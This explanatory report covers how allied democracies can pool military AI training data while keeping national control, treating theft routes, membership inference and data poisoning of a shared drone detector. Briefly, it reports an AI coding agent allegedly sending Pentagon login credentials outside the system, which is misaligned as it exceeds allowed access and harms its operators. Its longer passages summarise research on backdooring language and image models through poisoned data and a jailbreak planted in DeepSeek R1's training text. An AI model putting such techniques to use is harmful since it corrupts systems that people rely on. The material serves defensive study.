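# How Allied Democracies Can Share Military AI Data Securely While Keeping National Control

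## What allied countries share and what they need to protect

In May 2026, NATO forces held exercises in southern Estonia, near the Russian border. A British soldier piloted a drone while an Estonian radar scanned for hostile ones, and a French unit stood ready nearby with strike drones and jammers. The British and French soldiers carried phones that mapped their own country's positions, but they could not see each other's positions or the Estonian radar data, so they could not easily work out who was best placed to stop an incoming threat. ABC News' *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the same gap across the alliance. In another exercise, American and Italian soldiers had the same phones and software but still could not exchange positions, so the Americans photographed their screens and sent the pictures to a group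 chat.

US Army engineers have built a system, the Data Backbone, that can carry such data between forces, but getting permission to share the data is proving harder. Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO's data-sharing system faces political hurdle* that allies "always crash into the issue of national rules". Britain is helping to develop the system, but its Defence Ministry will not declassify sensitive information just to share it there.

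Allies might share live radar tracks as well as the large stores of images and recordings used to train military AI systems. Few countries have enough training data of their own to cover every weapon, season and landscape, so pooling it can produce better systems. However, adversaries would like to steal or corrupt the pooled data, and every country that contributes gives up some control over its data.

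### Who shares with whom

Five kinds of arrangement supply most of the real cases:

- NATO, an alliance of 32 countries, adopted a strategy in 2025 that treats data as a strategic asset, as Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) reports.
- The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence unusually closely.
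- AUKUS joins Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States in work on submarines and advanced military technology, including AI.
- The European Union funds joint defence projects, among them a Thales-led effort to link battlefield sensors that eight nations have tested live, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test*.
- Ukraine signs bilateral agreements, such as the AI deal with Britain that the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) announced in August.

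Countries in the same grouping still have to agree on what they may do with each other's data. NATO countries had begun to agree on principles for the responsible use of military AI, but US policy has since moved towards speed and away from regulatory constraint, according to *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence*, a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026).

### Three allies and a drone detector

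In a hypothetical case, allies A, B and C each want software that spots hostile drones in camera images. A holds 600,000 labelled images, B holds 300,000 and C holds 100,000. Together they have a million, which is ten times what C has alone but only two thirds more than A has. Judged by the number of images, A gains the least from pooling and puts the most at risk. But the number of images is only a rough guide, because A may badly need C's images if they are the only ones that show drones over snow.

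A dataset of a million images is realistic. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, a platform Britain can now access, draws on millions of images and other data from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. The data shows tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

The detector takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to contain a drone. It computes the score using a long list of numbers called model weights, which start out more or less random. Its training data consists of images and labels that give the right answer for each image, such as "drone" or "bird". During training, the software scores an image, compares the score with the label and turns the error into a number called the loss. A common choice of loss is the negative natural logarithm of the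 score for the right answer. If the image shows a drone, a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The software adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process with more images, many thousands of times. If training goes well, the detector also gives high scores to drones in images it wasn't trained on.

An AI model learns to recognize drones from examples rather than from a written rule, so someone who can change the examples can change what it identifies as a drone. This is the starting point of NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that American agencies wrote with their British, Australian and New Zealand counterparts.

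Developers also need test data, labelled images that they keep out of training and use to measure how often the detector is right. Once forces deploy it, the detector works on operational data, the live or recorded inputs on which soldiers and AI systems act. Operational drone video can later become training data once someone has labelled it. In Ukraine, systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to Defence Ministry figures that Antoniuk cites.

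### What theft and tampering do

An adversary gains different things from each of these items.

| Item | What a thief learns | What tampering does |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | What the owner's sensors can see, at what range and in what weather, and which enemy equipment they have recorded | The model learns from false examples, and the error lasts until someone retrains it |
| Labels | Which objects the owner's analysts can tell apart, and which they confuse | The model learns wrong answers from genuine pictures, such as "bird" for a certain drone |
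| Test data | Which situations the developers thought to check, and which they left out | A faulty model passes, or a sound one fails |
| Operational data | Where forces and sensors are now | Soldiers or software act on a false picture, even if the model is sound |
| Model weights | A working copy of the detector, to run and probe at leisure | The model's behaviour changes, although the training data is intact |

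Some thefts also do harm for longer than others. A stolen position report may be useless by the next day, while stolen infrared images can show the limits of a camera that an army will use for another ten years. Stolen weights may be the worst loss. With a copy of the detector, an adversary can test paint, shapes and flight paths unnoticed until the score drops. The copy may also reveal some of the training images. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) notes that large models can memorise patterns in their training data and may expose information about individual examples. Restricting access to A's images therefore protects A less than it seems to if everyone receives the weights.

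Security specialists usually describe what they are protecting as confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Chatham House reports that an intelligence leak from the US administration in 2025 raised concern about how NATO's strongest member handles sensitive data on military operations.

Integrity means that data stays as its source recorded it, except for authorised changes. Ukraine's DELTA system, a shared digital map of the battlefield, shows why this matters. A US Army officer who had observed the system told the Associated Press that when more Russian missiles than usual began getting through, Ukrainian engineers took less than an hour to find in the recorded data that the missiles were diving from a different altitude, and that Ukraine moved its air defences to match. If an intruder had altered the altitude records,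 the same analysis would have led Ukraine to move its air defences to the wrong place.

Availability means authorised users can get the data when they need it. Ukrainian forces have relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX, for battlefield communications. Chatham House cites this as a case where decisions by a private company and its leaders may influence military operations.

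Improving one of these can worsen another. In the Estonian exercise, the radar data never reached the French unit, so it was useless to them whether or not anyone stole or altered it. Sending it to more phones would have fixed that, but it would also have given an enemy more phones to capture.

### Location, law and practical control

Data sovereignty is a state's ability to decide, in law and in practice, who may hold, read, use and pass on its data. According to Maathuis and Cools's *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* (2025), states seldom define sovereignty explicitly in their cyber security and digital strategies. ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) that Canada's official definition conflates who can access data, who can administer the systems and which legal demands apply. Allies negotiating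 over a pool of images can negotiate more clearly if they distinguish where the data is located, which laws apply to it and who controls it in practice.

Suppose C stores its 100,000 images in a data centre in its own capital, and a company headquartered in A runs the data centre. The data's location, usually called data residency, is C. C's courts have authority over the data centre, but A's courts may be able to order the company to hand over data it holds anywhere. Practical control depends largely on whether the company's engineers can read the images, and on what happens to the service if A tells the company to stop supporting it.

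Canada has examined this problem for its own civilian data. The government's older white paper, *Data Sovereignty and Public Cloud*, concluded that keeping data in the country does not stop foreign laws from applying to it. It named American surveillance law as the main risk, because the United States could compel a company under its jurisdiction to turn over Canadian data without telling Canada. The government's later framework, *Digital Sovereignty*, adds that choosing a Canadian supplier does not guarantee protection from foreign laws either. It also reports that the government found no documented case of a foreign government seeking Canadian enterprises' data from their suppliers, though this offers limited reassurance if such orders can be secret.

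Practical control is the hardest of the three to judge from a contract. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* describes how the Commission assessed it when buying cloud services for EU institutions. The Commission scored bidders on eight objectives, including separate ones for legal jurisdiction, data and AI, and day-to-day operation. Each objective gets a level from 0 to 4, and the lowest level becomes the overall result, so a provider cannot make up for exposure to foreign law with a well-placed data centre. The Commission set the minimum at level 2, which is called "Data Sovereignty". At that level, customers control their encryption keys and the location and deletion of their data, but the service may still lose its security updates if a foreign technology supplier cuts it off. An ally that asks only for "data sovereignty" could therefore get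 a service with this weakness.

Most countries cannot have complete control. The Commission found its own top level unrealistic for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. On the military side, Chatham House judges that a fully sovereign European infrastructure would be hugely expensive and take years, perhaps decades, to build. Allies therefore have to choose which forms of dependence to accept.

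### Why a model is harder to share than a report

Allies shared secrets long before AI and have rules for doing so. Under originator control, whoever supplies information decides who else may receive it. This rule suits documents because a report that country C gives country B remains recognisable as C's, and C can ask B to destroy its copies if relations worsen. B may cheat, but both countries know what destroying the report would involve.

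Training breaks that link. If all the images in the pool count equally, the quantity that training lowers is

L = 0.6 L<sub>A</sub> + 0.3 L<sub>B</sub> + 0.1 L<sub>C</sub>

where L<sub>A</sub> is the average loss on A's images, and likewise for B and C. Images from all three allies pull on the same weights. No tenth of the finished file belongs to C. Nor can C subtract its influence afterwards, because each adjustment started from weights that earlier images, A's and B's among them, had already shaped.

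Suppose C leaves and wants its contribution back. Deleting the 100,000 images from storage is easy, but removing their trace from every model that used them can take a great deal of computation, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) observes in a survey of open problems. The clean solution is to retrain from scratch on the remaining 900,000 images. If A leaves instead, B and C have only 400,000 images for retraining, and possibly a much worse detector. Machine unlearning tries to reach the result of retraining with less computation, but the same survey says that the accuracy of most such methods is still poorly understood. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term for language models, points out that many methods described as unlearning only change a model's responses to certain prompts, and do not aim to match a model that never had the data. A country that accepts a promise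 to "unlearn" its images should ask whether the method aims to match retraining or only changes some of the model's responses.

When one ally withdraws its data, even perfect retraining can expose the data of the allies who stay, because the differences between the old model and the new one can reveal information about it. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few of the parties can reconstruct essentially all the training data, under any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies. This is a mathematical result about particular tasks, which may not include drone detection, but it gives A and B a reason to care how C leaves.

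The NSA guidance recommends generally classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If A's infrared feed is secret, then by default so is the alert that the detector produces from it, and B's soldiers in the next wood may not be allowed to see the warning. The allies could build the detector together and still face the problem the British and French had in Estonia.

For this reason, Maathuis and Cools argue that a state that wants to keep control must govern the AI models as well as the data that went into them. The need is even clearer for faults in the data than for secrets. The NSA warns in its guidance that inaccurate training data can compromise a model and any later model built on it, whether the inaccuracy was an accident or data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Suppose B builds on the shared detector to guide an interceptor missile. Mislabeled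 images from C could then affect a weapon that C has never seen, and if C discovered the mistake, it would not know to warn B about the missile.

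## Working out who could steal shared data

If allies A, B and C pool their drone images, a thief could target the networks that carry the images, the people and companies that handle them, or the detector the allies train on them. Governments rarely publish details of stolen military training data, so the best-documented cases come from phone networks, government cloud services and commercial AI companies, but the allies would depend on much the same equipment and suppliers.

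### Intrusion from outside

An outside intruder needs a machine that the internet can reach and a flaw in its software, often an old one. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from agencies in 13 countries, describes a campaign that dates from at least 2021 and overlaps with the activity of a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon. The intruders had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and the agencies had not seen them use any that were unknown to the software's makers. Prompt updates would probably have stopped many of the break-ins.

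Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine large American phone and internet companies, including Verizon and AT&T, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (Defense One, 2025) reports that the group targeted some 80 countries and that the FBI notified at least 600 organisations. A notification meant only that the group had shown interest in an organisation's systems, not that it had stolen data. The FBI told Cybersecurity Dive that there were more than 200 targets in the United States. The wider campaign also targeted military networks.

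Copying a file leaves the original in place, so victims have to look for other signs of theft. In this campaign, these were mostly in routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. The intruders added their own addresses to the routers' lists of permitted machines, opened extra routes for remote access and built channels that blended into normal traffic. Some of these changes made the intruders' activity look local in the logs. CISA (2025), the American cyber security agency, notes that such routers are often difficult to monitor. T-Mobile's security team searched for months in 2024 before its chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system in a data centre, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

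Removing intruders from one company does not end the problem. A congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had equipment, data centre space and network links in the United States after years of crackdowns (DiMolfetta, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, August 2026). One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes a separate Chinese group's three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks.

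Secrecy between partners can make this worse. Gallagher found that CISA had a report in 2022 warning of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, and kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through an outdated phone protocol the report had flagged. Still, an ally that knows its network is weak has similar reasons to say nothing, and its partners would keep sending it data.

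The records kept about a pool need protection too. On 25 November 2026, intruders breached Canada's system for processing export permits for controlled goods and technology. The breach compromised about 125,000 documents and affected some 4,600 people and organisations, according to Xinhua's *Canada says 125,000 government files affected in cyber breach* (2026), which cites Canada's foreign ministry. SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada's defence minister confirmed the attackers had stolen data. Permit applications can show who is buying which equipment. Similarly, a log of B's requests for infrared images of one type of drone would show an adversary that B is worried about that drone.

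### Insiders, contractors and labellers

An insider with a motive to steal can take any data their account can open. Jack Teixeira, an airman who helped maintain computer systems at an American air base, posted classified documents in an online chat group, including some about Ukraine and American allies. The US Air Force's inspector general found in 2023 that people in his unit had noticed suspicious behaviour and had not fully reported it. Colleagues may therefore notice signs of an insider before anything unusual appears in the access logs. In the logs, the usual sign is a jump in volume, such as an analyst who normally opens 400 images a day suddenly opening 40,000. NSA advises organisations to guard training data against insiders as soon as it arrives.

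Labelling gives many more people access to the data. At ten seconds an image, one person would need about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks, to label a million images, so the allies would be tempted to hire a company to do it.

Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026, hackers reached it through a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than 4 terabytes of data. Mercor had not confirmed that figure when TechRepublic published *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which listed as established facts that the attack had hit Mercor and that at least one major client had paused work. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven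 class-action lawsuits over exposed data that included contractors' biometrics and screenshots, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

The possible loss of training methods matters most for the drone detector. A labelling company would hold the allies' images along with instructions such as "if the tail is forked, mark it as type 2". An adversary who read those instructions would know which part of the drone to change. The Mercor attackers also got in through software the company had reason to trust, so vetting its employees would not have kept them out. A mismatch between the installed library and the version its developers had approved would have been an earlier sign.

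Contractors can also leak data accidentally. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes a WIRED investigation into a contractor's personal AI coding agent, which allegedly had access to a Pentagon system and appeared to send login credentials and network details outside it. If the allegation is right, an adversary would not have needed to recruit anyone to get that information.

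### The cloud company's own staff

Engineers who maintain a cloud service may be able to reach data that the customer's own soldiers cannot. In *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, the American newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025). The Pentagon required people who handled sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired Americans with security clearances as "digital escorts". The engineer described a job, and the escort pasted the engineer's commands into the federal cloud. Many escorts could not judge what the commands did. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

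The investigation revealed an opportunity for spying but did not document a theft. The weakness was still serious, because Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data and the arrangement had lasted nearly a decade. According to ProPublica, a security plan that Microsoft gave the Pentagon did not mention engineers in China or any other foreign engineers, so a customer who read it would have missed the problem.

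Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on these systems in July 2025. In September the Pentagon began to require escorts with the right technical skills, and logs that record each command and the country of the person behind it, as ProPublica reported. A law signed that December bars anyone based in China or other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems, according to Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. These protections cover the Pentagon's systems. If B and C rent space from the same company, they need to negotiate their own, and to ask where the maintenance staff sit. (Governments can also make legal demands on a cloud company, which is a separate risk.)

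Decoys can reveal a theft that the host has missed or concealed. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and decoy credentials. BagheeraAltered's *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (2026) reports that outsiders then opened some of the addresses and used some of the credentials. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported thefts from three companies that run AI models for customers. The allies could plant similar decoys in the notes attached to their images. If someone uses a decoy, the allies have good evidence of a leak, but unused decoys prove little, because a careful thief may never touch them.

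### The least protected ally and the ally that spies

CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that if one nation's cyber security is weak, shared data becomes a liability for all of them. Salt Typhoon's methods support this, because the intruders took over devices whose owners did not interest them, then used trusted connections to reach networks that did. An adversary that wants A's images may therefore start by attacking C. The first signs would probably appear in C's logs, which A cannot see unless the allies have agreed to share them.

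Allies sometimes avoid the danger by refusing to connect their systems. According to CEPA, the AUKUS partners cannot exchange even the least sensitive data because they have no common standard for accrediting systems that hold shared data. This keeps an intruder from crossing from one partner's systems to another's, but it also defeats the purpose of the partnership.

Allies may also steal data. In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used a partnership with Denmark's military intelligence service to tap Danish internet cables and spy on senior politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway between 2012 and 2014. The targets included Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor. DR based its account on an internal Danish investigation from 2015. French President Emmanuel Macron called such spying between allies unacceptable, and Merkel agreed. The affair damaged trust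 in Denmark as well as in the United States, and Norway and Sweden asked Denmark to explain what it had allowed.

Germany, one of the countries spied on in the Danish case, had itself spied on friendly governments, German media reported in 2015. States spy on allies to check their promises or prepare for negotiations, and they often go on cooperating afterwards. The Danish spying went through the shared system, and A, B and C face the same risk. B might be allowed to search the pool for drones but use that access to study the limits of A's cameras. The sign would be searches that do not fit the agreed purpose, such as repeated requests for A's blurriest images. CEPA says NATO governments outside the Five Eyes often mistrust each other, so an agreed way to investigate such searches may matter as much as the logs.

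### What the trained detector gives away

The detector can also reveal its training data to someone who has no access to the pool. In membership inference, an attacker who already has an image tests whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to have a lower loss on their training images. Suppose similar detectors that were not trained on a certain picture give the right answer a score of 0.80, a loss of 0.22, while the allies' detector gives it 0.99, a loss of 0.01. The gap suggests that the picture was in the pool. If the picture came from the adversary's own secret test range, the adversary has learned that someone there is passing pictures to the allies.

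Such tests are often unreliable. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested an attack on language models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, trained on web text. The attack compared a model's loss on a passage with the losses of reference models trained with and without that passage. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranked the right one higher less than 70% of the time in practical settings, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many verdicts on individual passages were no more stable than a coin toss. This offers the allies only limited reassurance, because developers usually train image detectors on the same pictures many times, which tends to increase leakage.

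Model inversion works without a candidate image. The attacker adjusts an artificial picture until the model gives it a high score for some category, and the result shows features that the model associates with that category. For "drone" this might be a useless blur of wings and propellers, but if a category covers one prototype that A photographed only a few times, the picture could show roughly what the prototype looks like.

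A model may also memorise individual examples, but it cannot memorise them all. A million images of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, so a 100-megabyte file of weights could hold at most a thousandth of them in that form. Rare images and repeated ones are most at risk, and C's few pictures of drones over snow might be among them. A detector returns a score rather than a picture, so recovering images from it is harder than from a model that generates them.

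An attacker without the weights has to send the detector many queries, often with tiny variations, which the allies can spot, but one who captures the weights in a field device can run the same tests undetected. The allies can reduce this risk by keeping the weights off devices that may fall into enemy hands, and by having the detector return "drone" or "no drone" instead of an exact score. Training with differential privacy, which adds measured noise, also limits membership inference, but the NSA notes that it can reduce accuracy.

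### What pooling changes for A, B and C

Suppose the chance of a serious break-in each year is 2% for A, 4% for B and 10% for C, and that the break-ins are independent. If each country keeps only its own images, the average yearly loss is

0.02 × 600,000 + 0.04 × 300,000 + 0.10 × 100,000 = 34,000 images.

If each ally keeps a copy of the whole pool, a thief needs to succeed only once to get all one million images. The chance of that is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.90), or 15.3%, and the average loss rises to about 153,000 images. The risk to A's images rises from 2% to 15.3%, mostly because C now holds them too. A theft from C would also yield ten times as many images as before.

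A single shared copy is safer. If the allies keep their originals at home and put one pooled copy on a host as well protected as A, the average loss is about 53,000 images and A's risk is about 4%. But a host with a million images may attract more determined thieves. If that doubles the host's risk to 4%, the average loss rises to about 73,000. Connections between the networks would increase the risk further, because an intruder could use one break-in to start the next.

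The ratings in this table are judgements about a version of the case where C has the weakest security, an outside company labels the images, and a commercial cloud company hosts the pool.

| Route | Likelihood | Damage | First countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion from outside | High | Every image the breached network can reach | Install updates promptly and check routers for unexplained changes |
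| Insider | Medium | Whatever one account can copy | Limit bulk copying and investigate unusual volumes |
| Contractor or labeller | High | Batches of images and the labelling instructions | Send small batches, for labelling only on machines the allies control |
| Cloud company's staff | Low | Possibly the whole pool, for years | Have qualified allied staff approve and log every maintenance command |
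| Least protected ally | High | Everything C holds or can open | Give C access to the host, not a full copy |
| Spying by an ally | Medium | Knowledge of a partner's sensors, and trust | Let each contributor see who searched its images |
| Trained detector | Medium | A working copy of the detector and traces of some images | Keep the weights off devices that an enemy could capture |

If the allies insist on three full copies, they should spend first on C's security, even though C supplies only a tenth of the images. Cutting C's yearly risk from 10% to 4% would lower the chance of losing the pool from 15.3% to 9.7%. Halving A's risk from 2% to 1% would lower it only to 14.5%.

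## Working out how poisoned data could harm a model

An adversary who can add or change images in the shared pool can alter what the allies' detector learns without stealing anything. The number of images needed depends on which mistake the adversary wants the detector to make and how many genuine images contradict the poisoned ones.

### How false examples change what a model learns

Training adjusts the detector's weights to lower the loss, so a picture of a drone labelled "bird" lowers the "drone" score for similar images, while correctly labelled pictures of similar drones raise it again. If the detector cannot distinguish the mislabelled pictures from the correctly labelled ones, the average loss is lowest when the "drone" score equals the share of those pictures labelled "drone".

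Suppose half the pool, 500,000 images, shows drones, and the detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.5. An adversary labels 250 of the drone images "bird". If those images are ordinary ones picked at random, the best score for a drone falls from 1 to 499,750 / 500,000, or 0.9995, and nobody would notice. General degradation, which makes the detector worse at everything, takes far more effort, because the adversary would have to mislabel half the drone images, or 250,000, to bring the score for an ordinary drone down to 0.5.

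The same 250 labels do much more harm if they all fall on one rare kind of drone. If the pool holds only 300 pictures of it, 50 honest labels remain, the best score is 50 / 300, or 0.17, and the detector stops raising the alarm for that drone, which is a targeted error. C's pictures of drones over snow are especially exposed to this kind of error. They are valuable because A and B have few of their own, but this also means A and B have little to check a false label against.

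A backdoor needs a trigger, such as a painted mark that appears on the 250 mislabelled drones and on nothing else in the pool. Because no correctly labelled image shows a marked drone, the detector gets the lowest loss by scoring marked drones near 0 and all other drones near 1. This arithmetic shows only which way training pushes the detector. Whether it learns the mark depends on how visible the mark is and how often training repeats it.

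*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, divides data poisoning in the same way. The allies can detect general degradation by testing a model on held-out images. The same test will reveal a targeted error if it includes enough pictures of the rare drone, but it will miss a backdoor unless an image happens to contain the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, likewise judge that developers can detect sabotage of a model's performance fairly easily, and worry more about hidden behaviour.

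The allies' detector gives one score per image, but a system that aims a jammer also has to locate the drone in the image. That gives a backdoor more ways to do damage. According to *ODPure* (2026), a trigger can make a detector that locates objects mislabel an object, miss it or report one that isn't there.

### Wrong labels and altered pictures

Someone at the labelling company could produce all of these false examples without altering any images. A second analyst looking at the images would probably spot the wrong labels, but checking one image in a hundred would turn up only two or three of the 250.

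An adversary can also leave the label correct and alter the picture. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes this as the more realistic attack for someone who can reach only the raw images. It is also harder to carry out, because the change has to affect training without people noticing it. And since the label is correct, the detector can learn from the drone's real shape and ignore what the adversary added.

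The allies should not assume that strict cyber security will stop an attacker from faintly altering military images. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do so, because such security protects both the data and the cameras. But the intruders in the Salt Typhoon campaign worked inside major networks for long periods, and an intruder who can copy stored images may also be able to overwrite them.

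### Poison from the web

The pool comes from the allies' own cameras, but their developers would probably start with a model that someone else had trained on pictures from the web. Liezenga and colleagues report that this common civilian practice is spreading to military systems, because building them without such models or open datasets is very slow and sometimes impossible. False examples that no ally supplied could therefore affect the detector.

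In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an outsider could get false examples into web data. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures while the dataset keeps the old captions. For $60 a year, a buyer could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05%. The same amount could buy control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces.

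The team bought some of these domains to count the downloads but served no false pictures. To measure the harm, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the attack changed how the model classified a chosen picture.

Their second method targeted the copies of Wikipedia that many language models learn from. Wikipedia makes these copies twice a month in a predictable order, so an attacker could insert a false statement just before an article is copied. The statement would stay in the copy even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could be poisoned this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expected account bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below that figure.

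Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. The most popular download tool can check these hashes, but three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without them. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes a picture. One dataset from 2018 contains 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

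Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain method and found none. A real case of web poisoning came in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that users could then get past the model's safety limits.

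The NSA advises organisations that build on another developer's model to obtain assurances that the model was not trained on data known to be compromised, but these assurances do not cover poisoned data that nobody has detected.

### How many bad examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether very large datasets make language models safer from poisoning. Researchers had long described the strength of an attack as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that they would. The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

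The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to whether the attack worked. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

In the allies' pool of a million images, 250 bad images would be 0.025% of the total and 0.25% of C's share. If the danger depends on the number of bad images rather than their percentage, pooling does not reduce the danger from C. Even a rule that accepts only up to 0.1% bad data would let through 1,000 bad images, four times the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed.

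Their result has limits even for language models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers tried few others. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that developers use to make a model safe and helpful. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch to German, and this backdoor slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text.

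The figure of 250 also does not carry over directly to an image detector. A language model learns by predicting text piece by piece, so one poisoned document with several hundred pieces of gibberish gives it several hundred examples to learn from. A mislabelled image in the allies' pool gives the detector only one wrong answer each time it is used in training. The trigger phrase was identical in every document, whereas a mark on a real drone looks different depending on distance, angle, light and weather.

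Experiments on detectors support this caution. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data alone did not reliably plant a backdoor in a detector, even when they greatly increased the amount. In one standard attack, three detectors gave marked objects the attacker's label more than 99% of the time, but they also reported the correct label for 45% to 76% of those objects. They cite earlier research showing that triggers added to images on a computer worked less well as physical objects in real scenes. Attackers who controlled the training process did much better, so the allies need to protect the machines that train the detector as carefully as the images.

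*CIS-BA* (2025) reports another test on a detector, in which the attack's success levelled off once poisoned images exceeded about 0.9% of the training data.

Liezenga and colleagues ran the test closest to the allies' case. They collected 1,456 images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, then added a coloured patch to some of the training images and changed their labels. With 20% of the images poisoned, the detector gave patched images the attacker's label at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, that rate reached 52% at most, but the detector's accuracy score on clean images had dropped from 94 to 72, which its developers would probably have noticed. Often, the detector also gave unpatched images the attacker's label at about the same rate as patched ones, which suggests that it had learned more from the wrong labels in general than from the patch.

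The following table converts the shares from these experiments into numbers of images in the allies' pool.

| Model | Share of training data poisoned | Result | Same share of 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 13 billion weights | 0.00016% | Reliable gibberish after the trigger phrase | 2 |
| Image model trained on LAION-400M | 0.00025% | Chosen picture misclassified 60% of the time | 2 or 3 |
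| Object detector in *CIS-BA* | 0.9% | Success levels off | 9,000 |
| Military vehicle detector | 20% | Success of 10% at most | 200,000 |

Neither percentages nor absolute numbers give a rule that fits all four results. Applied to a million images, the lowest percentage gives two or three images, which would hardly plant a backdoor in the allies' detector, and the highest gives 200,000, twice as many as C contributes. An absolute figure of about 250 doesn't fit the Dutch result, where poisoning 20% of the dataset, fewer than 300 images, achieved little. The LAION-400M attack needed such a small share partly because it aimed to change the answer for only one picture. The allies can use 250 as a cautious planning figure, but they have no good estimate of how many poisoned images would compromise a detector trained on a million military images.

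### When clean data strengthens a poison

The 900,000 honest images from A and B may not weaken whatever is wrong with C's. Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data to the poison made little difference. In November 2026, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues) showed that clean data can even make the poison stronger.

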